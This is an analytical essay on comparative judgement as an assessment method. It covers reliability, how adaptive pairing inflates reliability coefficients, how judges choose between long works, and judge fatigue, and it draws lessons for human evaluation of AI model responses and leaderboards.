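By contrast, an earlier study of 60 essays by students on an intensive English course reached a reliability of about 0.90 after around 11 comparisons per essay. Another study, of 50 exam essays that averaged 272 words and ranged from weak to very strong, reached 0.95 after 20 comparisons per essay. But short texts do not guarantee such results. A third study, of 35 pieces of writing, reached only 0.72 after about 20 comparisons per piece.

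The Louvain researchers cannot tell whether the length of their essays or the narrow range of quality made the difference, because their collection had too few long essays by weaker writers to form a set with a wide range. They think the range is the more likely cause, since several other studies have found that judges struggle with texts of similar quality. Few studies have tested length systematically. It could make judgments less reliable by tiring judges, or more reliable by giving them more evidence of how well someone writes.

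The approximation partly supports their view, since a difference in spread is enough to explain the gap. An SSR of 0.80 after 20 to 25 comparisons corresponds to a spread of about 1 logit, while an SSR of 0.90 after 11 would require about 3 logits. But if longer texts made judges less consistent, that would also have reduced the spread in logits, so the calculation can't separate the two causes either.

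The paper describes 0.82 as the level at which reliability stopped improving, because in the first study SSR rose by less than 0.01 between 27 and 29 comparisons per essay. This is weak evidence of a ceiling, since two more comparisons should add only about 0.01 at that stage anyway. Doubling the total could still have raised SSR to about 0.90.

Judges compared essays on five different questions about as reliably as essays on the same question. This is encouraging for model evaluation, but all the essays were arguments of similar length, and judges didn't need sources to assess the writers' English. Comparing a legal memo with a medical report would be much harder.

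### How adaptive pairing promises to save comparisons

If one-sided comparisons provide little information, one way to avoid them is adaptive pairing, which uses the results so far to choose pairs of similar estimated quality for the judges to compare.

Kimbell describes how the e-scape project paired its 357 design portfolios for comparison. The first round paired them at random, and each winner got a point. In the next three rounds, the software paired portfolios with the same number of points, as in a Swiss chess tournament. It then estimated a score for every portfolio and began choosing pairs about 0.67 logits apart. At that distance the better portfolio should win two times out of three, so a judge has a reasonable chance of seeing the difference, and the comparison still provides about 90% of the information of an even match. The software updated the scores after each round and stopped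 after 17.

The judges made 3,416 comparisons, about 19 per portfolio and less than 6% of all possible pairs. SSR was 0.95. Other adaptive sessions produced similar figures. In *Using adaptive comparative judgement to obtain a highly reliable rank order*, Whitehouse and Pollitt (2012) reported 0.97 for 564 geography essays that 23 teachers and examiners compared.

The expectation that adaptive pairing would save comparisons came from computerised tests that choose each question to suit the person's estimated ability. These tests can match the accuracy of an ordinary test with half as many questions or fewer. The approximation suggests that comparative judgement could save a similar amount, but only when items differ widely. With a spread of 2 logits, random pairs provide 0.12 units of information on average and perfectly even matches provide 0.25, so ideal pairing could halve the number of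 comparisons. With a spread of 0.5 logits, random pairs provide 0.22, so perfect pairing would save only about a tenth of the comparisons, and pairing items 0.67 logits apart would save none. Adaptive pairing therefore saves the smallest share of comparisons on sets of closely matched responses, which need the most comparisons.

### How lucky wins become false differences

Suppose forty reports are equally good, but report X has won most of its early comparisons by luck and has an estimated score of 1 logit. With random pairing, its next ten opponents have an average score of about 0. A report that really was 1 logit better would win about seven of these comparisons. X wins about five, so its estimated score falls.

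With adaptive pairing, the next ten opponents also have estimated scores of about 1, and they also got there by luck. X again wins about five comparisons. This time the model predicts five wins, because the opponents' estimated scores match X's, so X's score stays at about 1. The same thing happens at the bottom of the scale, where unlucky reports are paired with each other and win half of their comparisons without rising.

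SSR then goes up because the false gap between lucky and unlucky reports adds to the variance of the scores, and because comparisons between closely matched reports provide the most information, which shrinks the standard errors. But this information is about how the lucky reports compare with each other. The evidence that they are better than the unlucky ones still comes mainly from a few early comparisons.

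Computerised tests avoid this problem because their designers measure the difficulty of each question beforehand, usually by trying it on several hundred people. Someone who guesses the first few answers correctly moves on to questions known to be harder, gets them wrong and returns to easier ones. In comparative judgement, as Verhavert and colleagues point out, the scores of both items in a comparison are still uncertain.

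Bramley and Wheadon (2015), in *The reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgment*, showed by simulation that adaptive pairing could produce an SSR above 0.8 from random data. The true reliability of such data is zero because there are no real differences between the items.

### The inflation in real assessments

Vitello and Bramley (2017), in *The effect of adaptivity on the reliability coefficient in comparative judgement*, looked for the same inflation with real examiners. *Is comparative judgement just a quick form of multiple marking* describes the design. One set of examiners used adaptive pairing and a separate set used random pairing to compare 150 GCSE English essays of about 500 words, each a diary entry or blog post about the pupil changing their mind. SSR was 0.97 with adaptive pairing and 0.70 with random pairing.

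To find out how much adaptive pairing had inflated the 0.97, Vitello and Bramley also had judges compare every essay with every other in a smaller group. Earlier results could not influence the choice of pairs, so the resulting scale showed how far apart the essays really were. The adaptive scale had exaggerated these distances, and correcting for this reduced its reliability from 0.97 to 0.82. The final published figures are slightly higher, at 0.84 for the corrected adaptive scale and 0.72 for random pairing.

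The true variance is about 32 times the error variance at a reliability of 0.97, but only about five times at 0.84. Raising the reliability from 0.84 to a genuine 0.97 would therefore take about six times as many comparisons.

The corrected figure is still higher than the one for random pairing, so adaptive pairing may have brought some real benefit. But the two sessions used different examiners, and the scores from random pairing correlated slightly better with the principal examiner's marks, both for the same essays and for a different essay.

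Kimbell reports a more worrying case from the International Baccalaureate. Two groups of judges used the adaptive software to rank the same essays on the theory of knowledge. SSR was 0.95, but the two rankings correlated at only 0.64. If the SSR had been accurate and the two groups had shared a standard, the correlation would have been about 0.95. The gap was much smaller in two earlier studies that used the same software for mathematics, where SSR was about 0.9 and the rankings from separate groups of judges correlated at 0.86 and 0.87. The size of the inflation therefore varies, and it can't be estimated from SSR alone.

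Kinnear and colleagues found a similar pattern across many assessments. The mean SSR was 0.92 in their 19 adaptive sessions, all of which had fewer than 52 comparisons per item, and 0.85 in the 32 non-adaptive sessions below that same limit. These were different assessments with different judges, so some of the gap may be a real difference in reliability. Kinnear and colleagues left the adaptive sessions out when they worked out their recommendations, so their advice to collect 20 comparisons per item and look for an SSR of at least 0.8 does not apply directly to adaptive software such as RM Compare.

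### Proposed repairs

One solution is to make the pairing less adaptive. Kimbell describes simulations by Rangel-Smith and Lynch, who worked on the e-scape software. They found that the inflation was worst in the first ten rounds and when judges were inconsistent. They recommended pairing items at least 1.5 logits apart instead of 0.67, and running at least 15 rounds before relying on SSR. With a gap of 2.5 logits, 12 rounds would be enough. Each item appears about once per round, so the number of rounds is roughly the number of comparisons per item. Bramley told Kimbell that 15 rounds with a gap of 1.5 logits should remove the inflation, and that an SSR above 0.9 would take 20 rounds.

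Pairing items across the wider gap loses much of the saving from adaptive pairing. At a spread of 1.9 logits, which Bramley considers realistic, a random pair provides about 0.12 units of information on average, compared with 0.15 for a pair 1.5 logits apart and only 0.07 for a pair 2.5 logits apart. Rangel-Smith and Lynch found that adaptive pairing could save ten rounds, but only when the items were very far apart, with a standard deviation of 6.6 logits. Bramley asks whether adaptive pairing is worth the trouble when random pairing gives a secure result with a little more judging. Kimbell replies that designers can adjust how adaptive the pairing is to suit the task. Bramley's doubt seems justified for closely matched items, because adaptive pairing saves so little judging there.

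Another solution copies computerised tests more closely. Verhavert and colleagues scored 140 economics essays without adaptive pairing and fixed those scores as a reference set. Each new essay is first compared with a reference essay from the middle of the scale. The software then estimates the new essay's score, pairs it with the reference essay closest to that estimate, and repeats these steps until the score is precise enough. An essay that wins early comparisons by luck is soon paired with reference essays that really are better, and it loses to them.

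They tested this by removing twenty essays from the original scale and having ten of the same examiners place them again. When the reference set had an SSR of 0.91, the scores had a standard deviation of 2.23 to 2.27 logits, compared with 2.15 on the original scale, so there was almost no stretching. When they used reference scores from an early stage of the session, with an SSR of 0.50, the standard deviation rose to 3.03 to 3.40 logits. The reference set therefore has to be reliable already, and they recommend an SSR of at least 0.80.

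Using a reference set also changes the number of decisions needed. In an ordinary session, each comparison provides evidence about two items that need scores. A reference essay already has a score, so comparing each of twenty new essays with ten reference essays takes 200 decisions, whereas giving each new essay ten comparisons in an ordinary session takes 100. Building the reference set took another 2,400. A reference set makes sense for an exam board that sets similar tasks every year, or for a developer who keeps the same prompts and wants to place each new model's responses on an existing scale. For a new prompt, someone would have to build a new reference set first.

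### When the risk applies to model responses

The same inflation can occur in model evaluation whenever judges' earlier choices determine which pairs come next and are also used to compute the final scores. The risk is greatest when each response appears in few comparisons and the responses are close in quality, because most of the early differences are then due to luck. All of these conditions hold if, for example, a developer has forty responses to one prompt and sends judges the pairs that look closest so far, with about ten comparisons per response. SSR could then be high even if another panel would rank the responses very differently.

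A leaderboard that matches models with similar ratings has the same problem on a different scale. Early luck usually matters little once a model has thousands of comparisons, because it has met enough different opponents. It matters more for a new model with thirty comparisons, particularly if a few early wins mean that the model now meets only the top models. The leaderboard can reduce this risk by pairing new models at random for longer and by still including some opponents with very different ratings.

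It is much safer to choose pairs using information that does not come from these judges. A developer can match responses by topic, length, or scores from a separate panel without turning this panel's lucky choices into false differences. A reward model is also safe if its training data came from elsewhere. But if the developer keeps retraining it on the new choices and using it to select the next pairs, lucky choices will again turn into false differences.

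Developers can measure the inflation before they recruit any judges. They run the pairing software with the planned number of items and comparisons, but replace every judge's choice with a coin toss. Since the choices are random, SSR should be close to zero on average. If it comes out at 0.6, the software can produce that value by chance, and random pairing is the better choice.

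## How judges choose between two long works

Comparative judgement scores come entirely from wins and losses, so they do not show how judges chose. To find out, researchers have watched judges at work, asked them to explain their choices, and altered the works to see whether the results change.

### Reading one work and remembering it

Sickinger, Pill and Brunfaut (2025), in *Exploring the scoring validity of holistic and dimension-based Comparative Judgements*, asked eight experienced English teachers in Austria to think aloud while comparing texts by pupils who were learning English. Six of them worked in much the same way. They first glanced at both texts for obvious features, such as whether the pupil had written a story as the task required. They read the left-hand text and noted its strengths and faults, then read the right-hand text, comparing it with the left, and chose. Sometimes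 a teacher stopped reading the second text in full once it looked clearly better or worse, and just picked out passages that supported the decision.

The other two teachers scanned, comparing a few extracts from each text and usually deciding quickly. One teacher's entire commentary on a pair was "The next two: clearly the right one." When a pair was close, they slowed down and read more. These two judged 28 and 24 pairs of short texts in the time the others took to judge between 6 and 12. They had been among the most reliable judges in an earlier phase of the project, so scanning does not seem to have hurt their judgement.

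That is reassuring for short texts by language learners, where almost any passage shows how well the writer knows English. But in a research report, the only wrong figure may be on page six, and a judge who reads only extracts will probably miss it.

Judges of long works also have to remember the first one while they read the second. Kelly, Richardson and Isaacs (2022), in *Critiquing the rationales for using comparative judgement*, repeat Bramley's warning that features of one exam script may affect how a judge interprets the other. Bramley also suspected that judges might, in effect, rate each script separately against an internal standard and then compare the ratings.

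*How do judges in Comparative Judgement exercises make their judgements?* (Leech and Chambers, 2022) describes ten examiners who ranked physical education exam scripts in sets of four. The instructions told them not to re-mark the scripts, but three added up marks anyway, and one of them ranked the scripts purely by their totals. Nine of the ten worked through nearly every question in every script. The exam had many short answers, which encourages marking, and having an observer may have made the examiners more thorough. Six of the ten went back to earlier scripts before settling on an order. Rereading helps when memory fades, but it takes a lot of time when each work is 3,000 words long.

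A judge's severity still cancels out when they rate the two works separately, unless their standard shifts between the first work and the second. Such a shift seems more likely when ten minutes of reading separate the two ratings. One examiner noticed an order effect and began each set with a different script, because "otherwise I find you end up with all the A's being number ones". This is only an anecdote, but showing each model's reports first equally often would at least stop such an effect from favouring one model.

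### Weighing unlike strengths

The judge has to turn several differences into one choice. One of the Austrian teachers thought the right-hand text had fewer mistakes but chose the left-hand one because it was "more daring". This was consistent with Sickinger and colleagues' instruction to value a wide range of language above accuracy. Judges of research reports rarely have such a rule, so they have to decide for themselves how many weak citations a clear structure can make up for, and two careful judges may decide differently.

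An alternative is to compare texts on one quality at a time, such as grammar or coherence, which the same teachers also did. This makes it clearer what each choice is about, but the teachers sometimes had trouble separating the qualities. One of them, asked only whether a text fulfilled the task, kept coming back to its lack of coherence. Someone would still have to decide how much each quality counts.

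### Which choices feel difficult

Van Daal and colleagues, in *The Complexity of Assessing Student Work Using Comparative Judgment*, had judges rate the difficulty of each choice from 1 (very easy) to 7 (very hard). They analysed three sets of comparisons. In two, the same 49 judges made 1,127 comparisons of essays about having children and 870 of essays about organ donation. In the third, 13 art or art history teachers made 2,193 comparisons of sections from visual arts portfolios, looking for originality.

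The paper counts a choice as "accurate" if it matches the panel's final ranking, as about four in five did. Judges found accurate choices easier when the two works were further apart in the ranking, but found inaccurate choices hard at any distance. For pairs an average distance apart, they rated inaccurate choices about 0.4 to 0.6 standard deviations harder than accurate ones. Among accurate choices, each additional standard deviation of distance lowered the difficulty rating by about 0.24 to 0.33 standard deviations. The paper's larger figures, up to 0.52, are the differences between the slopes for accurate and inaccurate choices.

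A work's rank combines many judges' reactions, so an individual judge may still struggle to choose between a work near the top of the ranking and one near the bottom. That judge may have noticed a strength that the others missed or cared less about, or may simply be tired.

An inaccurate choice is not necessarily a mistake, either. When works have a quality spread of 1.5 logits and are paired at random, the Bradley–Terry model predicts that judges will choose the lower-scoring work about 21% of the time. Each choice in this study also helped determine the ranking that the researchers checked it against, which makes the judges look slightly more accurate than they were.

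Difficulty ratings are only a rough guide to which choices are doubtful. Distance and accuracy together explained 9% to 15% of the variation in the ratings, and some judges found the whole task harder than others. An error that nobody noticed also won't show up in the ratings. In the earlier example of two heat pump reports, the nine judges who preferred the confident report that misused a study may well have found the choice easy.

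Because people may not report difficulty accurately, Gijsen, van Daal and colleagues (2021), in *The Complexity of Comparative Judgments in Assessing Argumentative Writing*, repeated the test with an eye tracker. They used pupil size to measure difficulty, since pupils widen with mental effort. They had 23 secondary school teachers compare ten pairs of essays each, none longer than a page, and got usable recordings from 16. The pattern was the same, but the effects were tiny. Pupils were 0.028 standard deviations smaller for accurate choices than for inaccurate ones, and among accurate choices they were another 0.017 smaller for each standard deviation of distance between the essays. The researchers also used 85% confidence intervals, which are narrower than the usual 95% intervals and so exclude zero more easily. The study therefore adds only a little support to the earlier finding.

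Teachers' eye pupils were smaller by 0.67 standard deviations for roughly every ten years of teaching experience. Gijsen and colleagues conclude that experience makes comparing easier. That is plausible, but pupils also shrink with age, and the more experienced teachers were presumably older.

The teachers were about as accurate as the Bradley–Terry model predicts. The paired essays were 0.73 logits apart on average in a ranking from earlier research, and at that gap the better essay should win about 67% of the time. The paper reports 120 accurate choices, or 63%. That implies about 190 choices in total, so the figure must include teachers beyond the 16 with usable recordings, who made only 160.

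### What sways a choice

Lesterhuis, van Daal and colleagues (2018), in *When teachers compare argumentative texts*, asked 27 Flemish teachers to explain each choice briefly after making it. The explanations contained 2,054 comments on the essays. In 19% of the comments, teachers used the wording of the official goals for argumentative writing, and in another 74% they made related points in their own words. In its summary of this study, *Is CJ a valid, reliable form of L2 writing assessment* gives 93.5% as the share of comments relevant to the quality being assessed. Teachers mentioned organisation in 61% of their explanations and argumentation in 59%. They mentioned only matters such as spelling, referencing and layout in about 1%.

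The 93.5% is less impressive than it sounds. The official goals include layout, so comments on an essay's length or white space counted as relevant. The teachers had also heard an introduction to the goals before they started. Most importantly, teachers give only the reasons they can put into words and are willing to share, which may not be the ones that decided their choice.

Chambers and Cunningham (2022), in *Exploring the Validity of Comparative Judgement*, avoided this problem by altering the works. Their experiment used the same ten examiners that Leech and Chambers observed. Volunteers rewrote 40 exam scripts, ten for each of four features, in ways that should not have earned extra marks. No examiner saw both the original and altered versions of a script. The intervals below are calculated from the published standard errors.

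| Change to the script | Effect on score (logits) | 95% interval | Approximate effect in marks (out of 60) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blanks in place of wrong answers | −1.04 | −1.92 to −0.16 | −5.2 |
| Handwriting that is easier to read | +0.93 | −0.02 to +1.88 | +4.7 |
| Better spelling, punctuation and grammar | +0.25 | −0.45 to +0.95 | +1.3 |
| Neater appearance | +0.19 | −1.28 to +1.66 | +1.0 |

A blank and a wrong answer both earn nothing under the mark scheme, but judges rated a script about five marks lower when it had blanks instead of wrong answers. In an earlier experiment with chemistry scripts, Bramley found an effect of about two marks in the same direction, though it was not statistically significant. The effect of handwriting is less certain, and it may be partly legitimate because examiners can't credit an answer they can't read.

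Chambers and Cunningham's experiment used ten scripts per feature, so it could easily have missed a real effect of spelling or appearance. They find the small effects reassuring, but the interval for neater appearance runs from a loss of about six marks to a gain of about eight.

The result for blanks is the most relevant to model responses. Suppose one model finds no reliable figure for heat pump savings and leaves it out, while another gives a wrong figure. The first report has a visible gap and the second looks complete. If judges react to gaps as these examiners did, training on their choices will encourage models to fill gaps even with wrong information. The comparison with exams is imperfect because a model can explain why it left the figure out, which is more useful to a reader than a blank.

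### Four judging profiles

Judges also differ in what they notice. In *Validity of Comparative Judgment Scores*, Lesterhuis, Bouwer and colleagues (2022) analysed explanations from 64 judges, including student teachers, teachers and examiners, who made 2,599 comparisons of argumentative essays. They statistically grouped judges who tended to mention the same things and settled on four profiles. The percentages show how often judges in each group mentioned an aspect when explaining a choice.

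| Profile | Judges | Argumentation | Organisation | Language use | Source use | Layout | Aspects per explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language-focused | 22 | 63% | 71% | 36% | 16% | 15% | 2.4 |
| Narrowly focused | 21 | 48% | 41% | 13% | 6% | 9% | 1.4 |
| Source-focused | 12 | 66% | 46% | 15% | 34% | 12% | 2.2 |
| Broadly focused | 9 | 55% | 71% | 28% | 33% | 49% | 3.0 |

Neither experience nor occupation predicted a judge's profile, so a developer could not get a balanced panel just by recruiting people from different jobs. The profiles explain only 2% of the variation in whether a judge mentioned argumentation, and at most 11% for any aspect. Some of the remaining variation probably depends on which texts are being compared. The paper cites a study by Humphry and Heldsinger in which judges more often based their choices on spelling, grammar and sentence structure when both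 texts were weak, and on audience, setting and character when both were strong.

The researchers infer from the weak profiles that comparing texts reduces the differences between judges. Their study can't show this, because no group of judges marked the same essays one at a time. The researchers also had too little data to test whether judges with different profiles choose different winners. The judges who seemed narrowly focused may simply have written shorter explanations.

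### Why a mixed panel can be better and agree less

Suppose report A is better organised and report B is better sourced. Five of ten judges care most about organisation and choose A, while the other five care most about sources and choose B. Only 20 of the 45 possible pairs of judges agree, an agreement rate of 44%. If all ten cared most about organisation, they would all choose A and the agreement rate would be 100%.

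If organisation and sources matter equally, A and B are about equally good, so the mixed panel's even split is a better answer than the unanimous panel's. The unanimous panel puts A far ahead because it gives B hardly any credit for its sources. Both kinds of judge would prefer a third report that was as well organised as A and as well sourced as B, so the mixed panel would still rank it first.

However, the make-up of the panel determines how much each quality counts. If eight judges care most about organisation and two care most about sources, A wins 80% of the time and scores about 1.4 logits higher, although nobody decided that organisation should count for so much. If only one judge sees the pair, the result depends entirely on which judge it is.

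### The dispute over validity

Kelly and colleagues argue that advocates of comparative judgement have not justified two of their central claims. The first is that people are better at comparing works than at rating them one at a time. Advocates usually cite Thurstone, or Laming's remark that all judgement is comparison. But Laming added that such comparisons are "little better than ordinal", and much of his book describes how human judgement goes wrong. Thurstone worked with things that people can take in almost at once. Pollitt has answered that the method works without Thurstone's psychological theory. Kelly and colleagues object that advocates can't use the theory to justify the method and also treat the theory's details as irrelevant.

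The second claim, which they call "intrinsic validity", is that the results must be valid because they combine experts' views. They point out that researchers rarely define who counts as an expert. Some also remove "misfitting" judges, whose choices differ too much from the rest, even though the variety of expert views is supposed to be a strength of the method.

In a study by McMahon and Jones, students and teachers judged written work on a chemistry experiment. The students gave priority to factual recall, while the teachers gave priority to scientific explanation. Both groups produced highly reliable scales, with coefficients of 0.89 and 0.87, so the coefficients can't be used to decide which group to trust.

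Jones and Inglis (2023) replied in a blog post, *The validity of comparative judgement*, because the journal does not publish responses. They agree that intrinsic validity would be a weak argument but deny ever relying on it, and they list a decade of studies that tested validity directly. In some of these, they compared the scores with other measures of the same ability. The correlations were generally modest with established tests of mathematical understanding and often high with marks.

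In other studies, researchers checked whether the scores reflected something they should not, such as writing skill. Among secondary pupils, numeracy predicted scores on open-ended mathematics tasks, but writing skill did not. Among primary pupils, both did. The choice of judges also mattered. When postgraduates who had not studied mathematics since the age of 16 judged mathematical work, their choices were unreliable and the resulting scores correlated only modestly with those from mathematicians' judgements.

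Jones (2024), in *Validity objections to comparative judgement*, concedes that advocates, including Jones, have written most of the literature, that researchers should be clearer about what they mean by an expert, and that the objection about removing judges has merit. To defend comparing over rating, Jones cites a study in which secondary school pupils assessed each other's work. Reliability averaged −0.02 when they rated each piece separately and 0.86 when they compared pieces. The result may not hold for trained examiners with a mark scheme.

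Jones also wrongly describes Thurstone's law as a claim that people are poor at absolute judgements and good at relative ones. The law is an equation that turns choices into distances on a scale, and it has nothing to do with how well people rate single works. This mistake gives some support to the complaint that the field treats its psychological foundations superficially.

Kelly and colleagues therefore make the stronger argument about theory. Jones and Inglis are right that validity should be tested, and their results for mathematics are encouraging. But those results do not apply to research reports, whose errors may be visible only when a judge checks the sources.

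Developers can still use these tests on model responses. They could have specialists check every citation in forty reports and see whether judges give higher scores to reports with more accurate citations. They could also have other people rate how well written each report is, and see whether the better-written reports score higher instead. Good writing seems to have raised primary pupils' scores in mathematics, which is a good reason to run this second check.

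## Judging time and fatigue

Tiredness can make a judge more lenient or more severe, less consistent, or more likely to skim or keep clicking on the same side of the screen. Pairwise comparison protects only against the change in severity, which affects both responses equally.

### Which effects of tiredness cancel out

When markers score essays one at a time, any drift in their severity changes the marks. In *The effect of raters fatigue on scoring EFL writing tasks* (Mahshanian and Shahnazari, 2020), four markers scored compositions by upper-intermediate learners of English and gave higher scores to the ones they marked later. If marking an essay late adds four marks, an essay that deserves 60 and is marked late will beat one that deserves 62 and is marked early. A judge who compares the same two essays late in the day overrates both by four marks, so the better one still wins.

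In *Judges' views on pairwise Comparative Judgement and Rank Ordering* (Walland, 2022), 15 experienced examiners of GCSE English compared pairs of essays and also ranked essays in packs of ten. One examiner recalled marking a script and wondering whether they had been too generous to one ten scripts back, but felt reasonably confident in the order after ranking essays against each other.

Careless choices make reports look closer in quality than they are, rather than cancelling out. Suppose one report is 1 logit better than another, so alert judges choose it 73% of the time. If tired judges choose at random for one pair in five, they choose the better report only 68% of the time, and the measured gap shrinks to about 0.78 logits. If every gap shrank in that proportion, a set of reports with a quality spread of 1 logit would need roughly 33 comparisons per report, instead of 22, to reach an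 SSR of 0.80.

A preference for one side does the same damage, as long as each report appears equally often on the left and the right. The damage is worse if one model's reports always appear on the left. A judge who picks the left-hand report without thinking in one out of five pairs will choose that model 60% of the time even when the reports are equally good, which makes the model appear to lead by 0.4 logits.

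Shortcuts are harder to detect because tired judges may all take the same one. Suppose careful judges split 60 to 40 over two reports, so any two judges agree 52% of the time. Later in the day they stop reading closely, and 90% choose the report with the clearer headings. Agreement rises to 82%, although the judges are judging less well.

### How long school judgements take

Judges of design work usually decide in little more than a minute. The table draws on two sources. *A holistic look at creativity* (Zhu, Buckley and colleagues, 2025) covers designs by pupils aged 10 to 14. The other source is a case study from RM, the company behind RM Compare, on applicants to a university interior architecture programme.

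| Work | Judges | Decisions per judge | Average time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pupils' annotated design sketches | 20 design students and recent graduates | 101 | 73 seconds |
| Pupils' brainstormed ideas | The same 20 | 101 | 69 seconds |
| Applicants' portfolios | 18 lecturers and alumni | About 37 | 76 seconds |

The first two figures are averages of the judges' median times, so a few very long decisions barely affect them.

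The time a judge takes to compare two essays depends heavily on how the judge works. At 250 words a minute, reading two 500-word essays in full takes four minutes, so the 100 pairs that each of Walland's examiners compared could take nearly seven hours. Some examiners decided after reading a paragraph or two. Others read the essays several times or resorted to a mark scheme, and did not find the method quick.

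One of the fast examiners kept wondering "am I going through these too quickly?" and sometimes stopped to spend a few more minutes on a pair, but always reached the same decision. This is mildly reassuring, but someone who rereads two essays after choosing between them is likely to look for confirmation of that choice. Another examiner suspected that anonymity and shared responsibility might make judges less careful.

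Walland suggests reassuring examiners that several judgements of each essay make up for the shorter time spent on each decision. Repeated judgements do average out random slips, but they can't correct for anything that all the judges skip. If twenty judges read only the first two paragraphs, the scale will be very reliable but will measure only the quality of those paragraphs. As with scanning, this may be close enough for a school essay but not for a research report.

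### Twenty designers and two hundred portfolios

A 2025 study by Jeffrey Buckley and Caiwei Zhu tested directly whether judges tire. RM Compare's *How to enjoy fries on the beach, undisturbed by seagulls* summarises it. Twenty industrial designers compared more than 200 portfolios by school pupils, who had designed ways to keep seagulls away from people's food. The software recorded the time of every decision.

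According to the summary, judges spent about 50 seconds on each pair, and no longer on close pairs than on obviously unequal ones. Most kept a steady pace and stayed consistent over dozens of decisions. A handful showed small changes of pace or signs of fatigue, which varied by judge. RM Compare, which sells the software, concludes that fatigue rarely limits the quality of an assessment. That is a strong conclusion to draw from 20 people and one task. Buckley and Zhu, whom the company quotes, write that the results "should be interpreted cautiously".

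A steady pace is also weak evidence of steady attention. Practice makes judges faster and tiredness may make them slower, so the two can offset each other. Judges can also spend 50 seconds on a pair without taking much in.

The finding about close pairs may matter more for model responses. In the earlier studies by van Daal and colleagues, judges generally found a pair harder when the works were closer in quality. If the designers felt the same, they noticed the difficulty but did not spend extra time on it. Not spending extra time does little harm when a pair is hard because the two works are equally good, since either choice is then defensible, but it does much more harm when the deciding evidence takes time to find. A judge who spends half an hour on every pair of reports will miss the misused heat pump study if finding it takes forty minutes.

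Zhu and colleagues probably describe the same judging sessions, because the design task was the same and the numbers of judges and pupils match. They report times longer than 50 seconds, perhaps because the two accounts average them differently. The judges compared the sketches first and then the brainstormed ideas, spending about four hours each in total. SSR was 0.75 for the sketches and 0.83 for the ideas, so reliability showed no sign of falling as the work went on.

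The second task may have been easier to agree on, since judges could count the ideas on each page. Several did, and one explained a choice by saying that "Quantity will lead to quality during brainstorm". Counting is quick and produces agreement whether or not the longer list is more creative. Zhu and colleagues cite an earlier study that found no link between the number of ideas and the quality of the design.

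The researchers also checked whether judges' reasons changed during each task. Judges had to explain their first 15 and last 15 choices, and the researchers sorted the explanations into categories such as novelty, usability and feasibility. For the sketches, judges mentioned novelty more often and feasibility less often at the end, but neither change was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Such a shift would have been an improvement anyway, because judges were told to choose the more creative design.

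Unlike a change in severity, a change in priorities would not cancel out. If judges cared most about feasibility in the morning and novelty in the afternoon, the winner of a pair would depend on when they saw it. The check was poorly suited to detecting inattention, though, because it covered only the 30 choices that the judges had to explain. Writing those explanations, which averaged 44 words for the sketches, probably kept them alert. Boredom would be more likely to show in the 71 choices in between.

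### Agreement that fell over ten weeks

Judges get tired within a session, and a rest should relieve this. They can also lose interest over weeks, and a good night's sleep may not restore it. Most judging in schools ends too soon for judges to lose interest this way, but data labelling often goes on for months.

*Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026) followed three students who labelled tweets in Setswana, a southern African language. They gave each tweet one of five labels, such as positive, negative or neutral. After a training round, they worked through seven batches of about 500 tweets between mid-March and late May.

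The researchers measured agreement with a form of kappa, which is 0 when people agree no more often than if they had labelled at random and 1 when they always agree. Kappa fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the last. With five labels, that means two students agreed on about 94% of tweets in the first batch and 68% in the last.

Runs of identical labels also grew longer. The average run was 1.4 to 1.5 labels in training and 1.7 to 1.9 in the last two batches, with a clear rise for two of the three students. Abdulmumin and colleagues interpret this as labelling on autopilot. They may be right, but run length also depends on how common each label is. A random order would give an average run of about 1.6 with the dataset's overall mix of labels, and 1.85 if a student's labels shifted to a split of 60%, 30% and 10%. The longer runs could therefore come from a change in the tweets or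 in how the students distinguished between labels.

Ordinary tiredness does not obviously explain the fall in agreement. By the sixth batch, the typical gap between labels was under nine seconds. At that speed, labeling 500 tweets takes about 75 minutes, but the last batch took a month. The researchers point out that the later batches coincided with deadlines and the end of the semester, when the students spread the work over more days.

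The researchers found that the best predictor of agreement was how close together in time the students labelled a tweet. Kappa was 0.98 for tweets that all three labelled within a minute of each other and 0.65 when the first and last labels were more than a day apart. They recommend paying attention to scheduling, but the data do not show that closer timing would have raised agreement. The students worked closest together in the early batches, when agreement was high anyway. Kappa was already down to 0.80 when the gap was between a minute and an hour, which is very little time for anyone's standards to drift. Students who labelled the same tweet within a minute of each other may also have been in the same room, where they could have discussed difficult tweets even without seeing each other's labels.

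Most of the disagreements were about whether a tweet was negative or neutral. A student who gradually began to expect stronger language before calling a tweet negative would disagree more and more with the others. If asked which of two tweets was more negative, the student would apply the new standard to both and might choose just as before. The fall in kappa therefore probably overstates how much agreement on pairwise comparisons would fall over the same ten weeks. Boredom would still reduce agreement, because a judge who has stopped reading the tweets cannot compare them.

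Work on search engines suggests that such effects are not limited to three students. In *The Crowd is Made of People*, Thomas, Kazai and colleagues (2022) analysed large-scale labelling of search results for Microsoft and found effects of fatigue and time of day, as well as a bias towards the left-hand side. Time of day complicates any analysis of fatigue, because someone who starts judging at nine in the evening may already be tired at the first pair.

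### Practice or neglect

Judges nearly always get faster, which can be a good or a bad sign. In the tweet study, the students sped up most between the first and second batches, while agreement held steady. Agreement fell most sharply between the fourth and fifth batches, from 0.82 to 0.64, after the students had stopped getting faster. They had spent no less time on tweets they disagreed about than on tweets they agreed about. The two Austrian teachers who scanned pupils' texts were also fast but not unreliable.

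Researchers check for boredom by plotting each judge's decision times against the order of the decisions. If times fall over the first ten or twenty pairs and then level off, the judge has probably just learned how the software works and what the essays are like. A sudden drop near the end is a stronger sign of boredom.

The order of judgments matters because averages over a whole session can hide neglect. A judge might spend a minute on each of the first 70 pairs, then lose interest and pick the left-hand work after five seconds in each of the last 30. The median time is still a minute. If the first 70 choices split evenly between left and right, the left-hand work wins 65% of the time overall, which is lopsided but not extraordinary. Plotting the times and choices in order makes it clear where the judge gave up.

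*Comparative Judgement for advancing research in applied linguistics*, a tutorial from Louvain, lists three signs of inattentive judging: very short decision times, a strong preference for one side, and choices that fit badly with the other judges'. It warns against treating any one of them as proof. A judge may disagree with the panel because they hold a different but reasonable view of the work.

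Long runs of clicks on one side also need careful interpretation, because careful judges can produce them by chance. When the responses in each pair are placed in random positions, about 9% of careful judges will pick the same side ten times in a row at some point in 100 decisions. A panel of twenty should therefore include one or two such judges.

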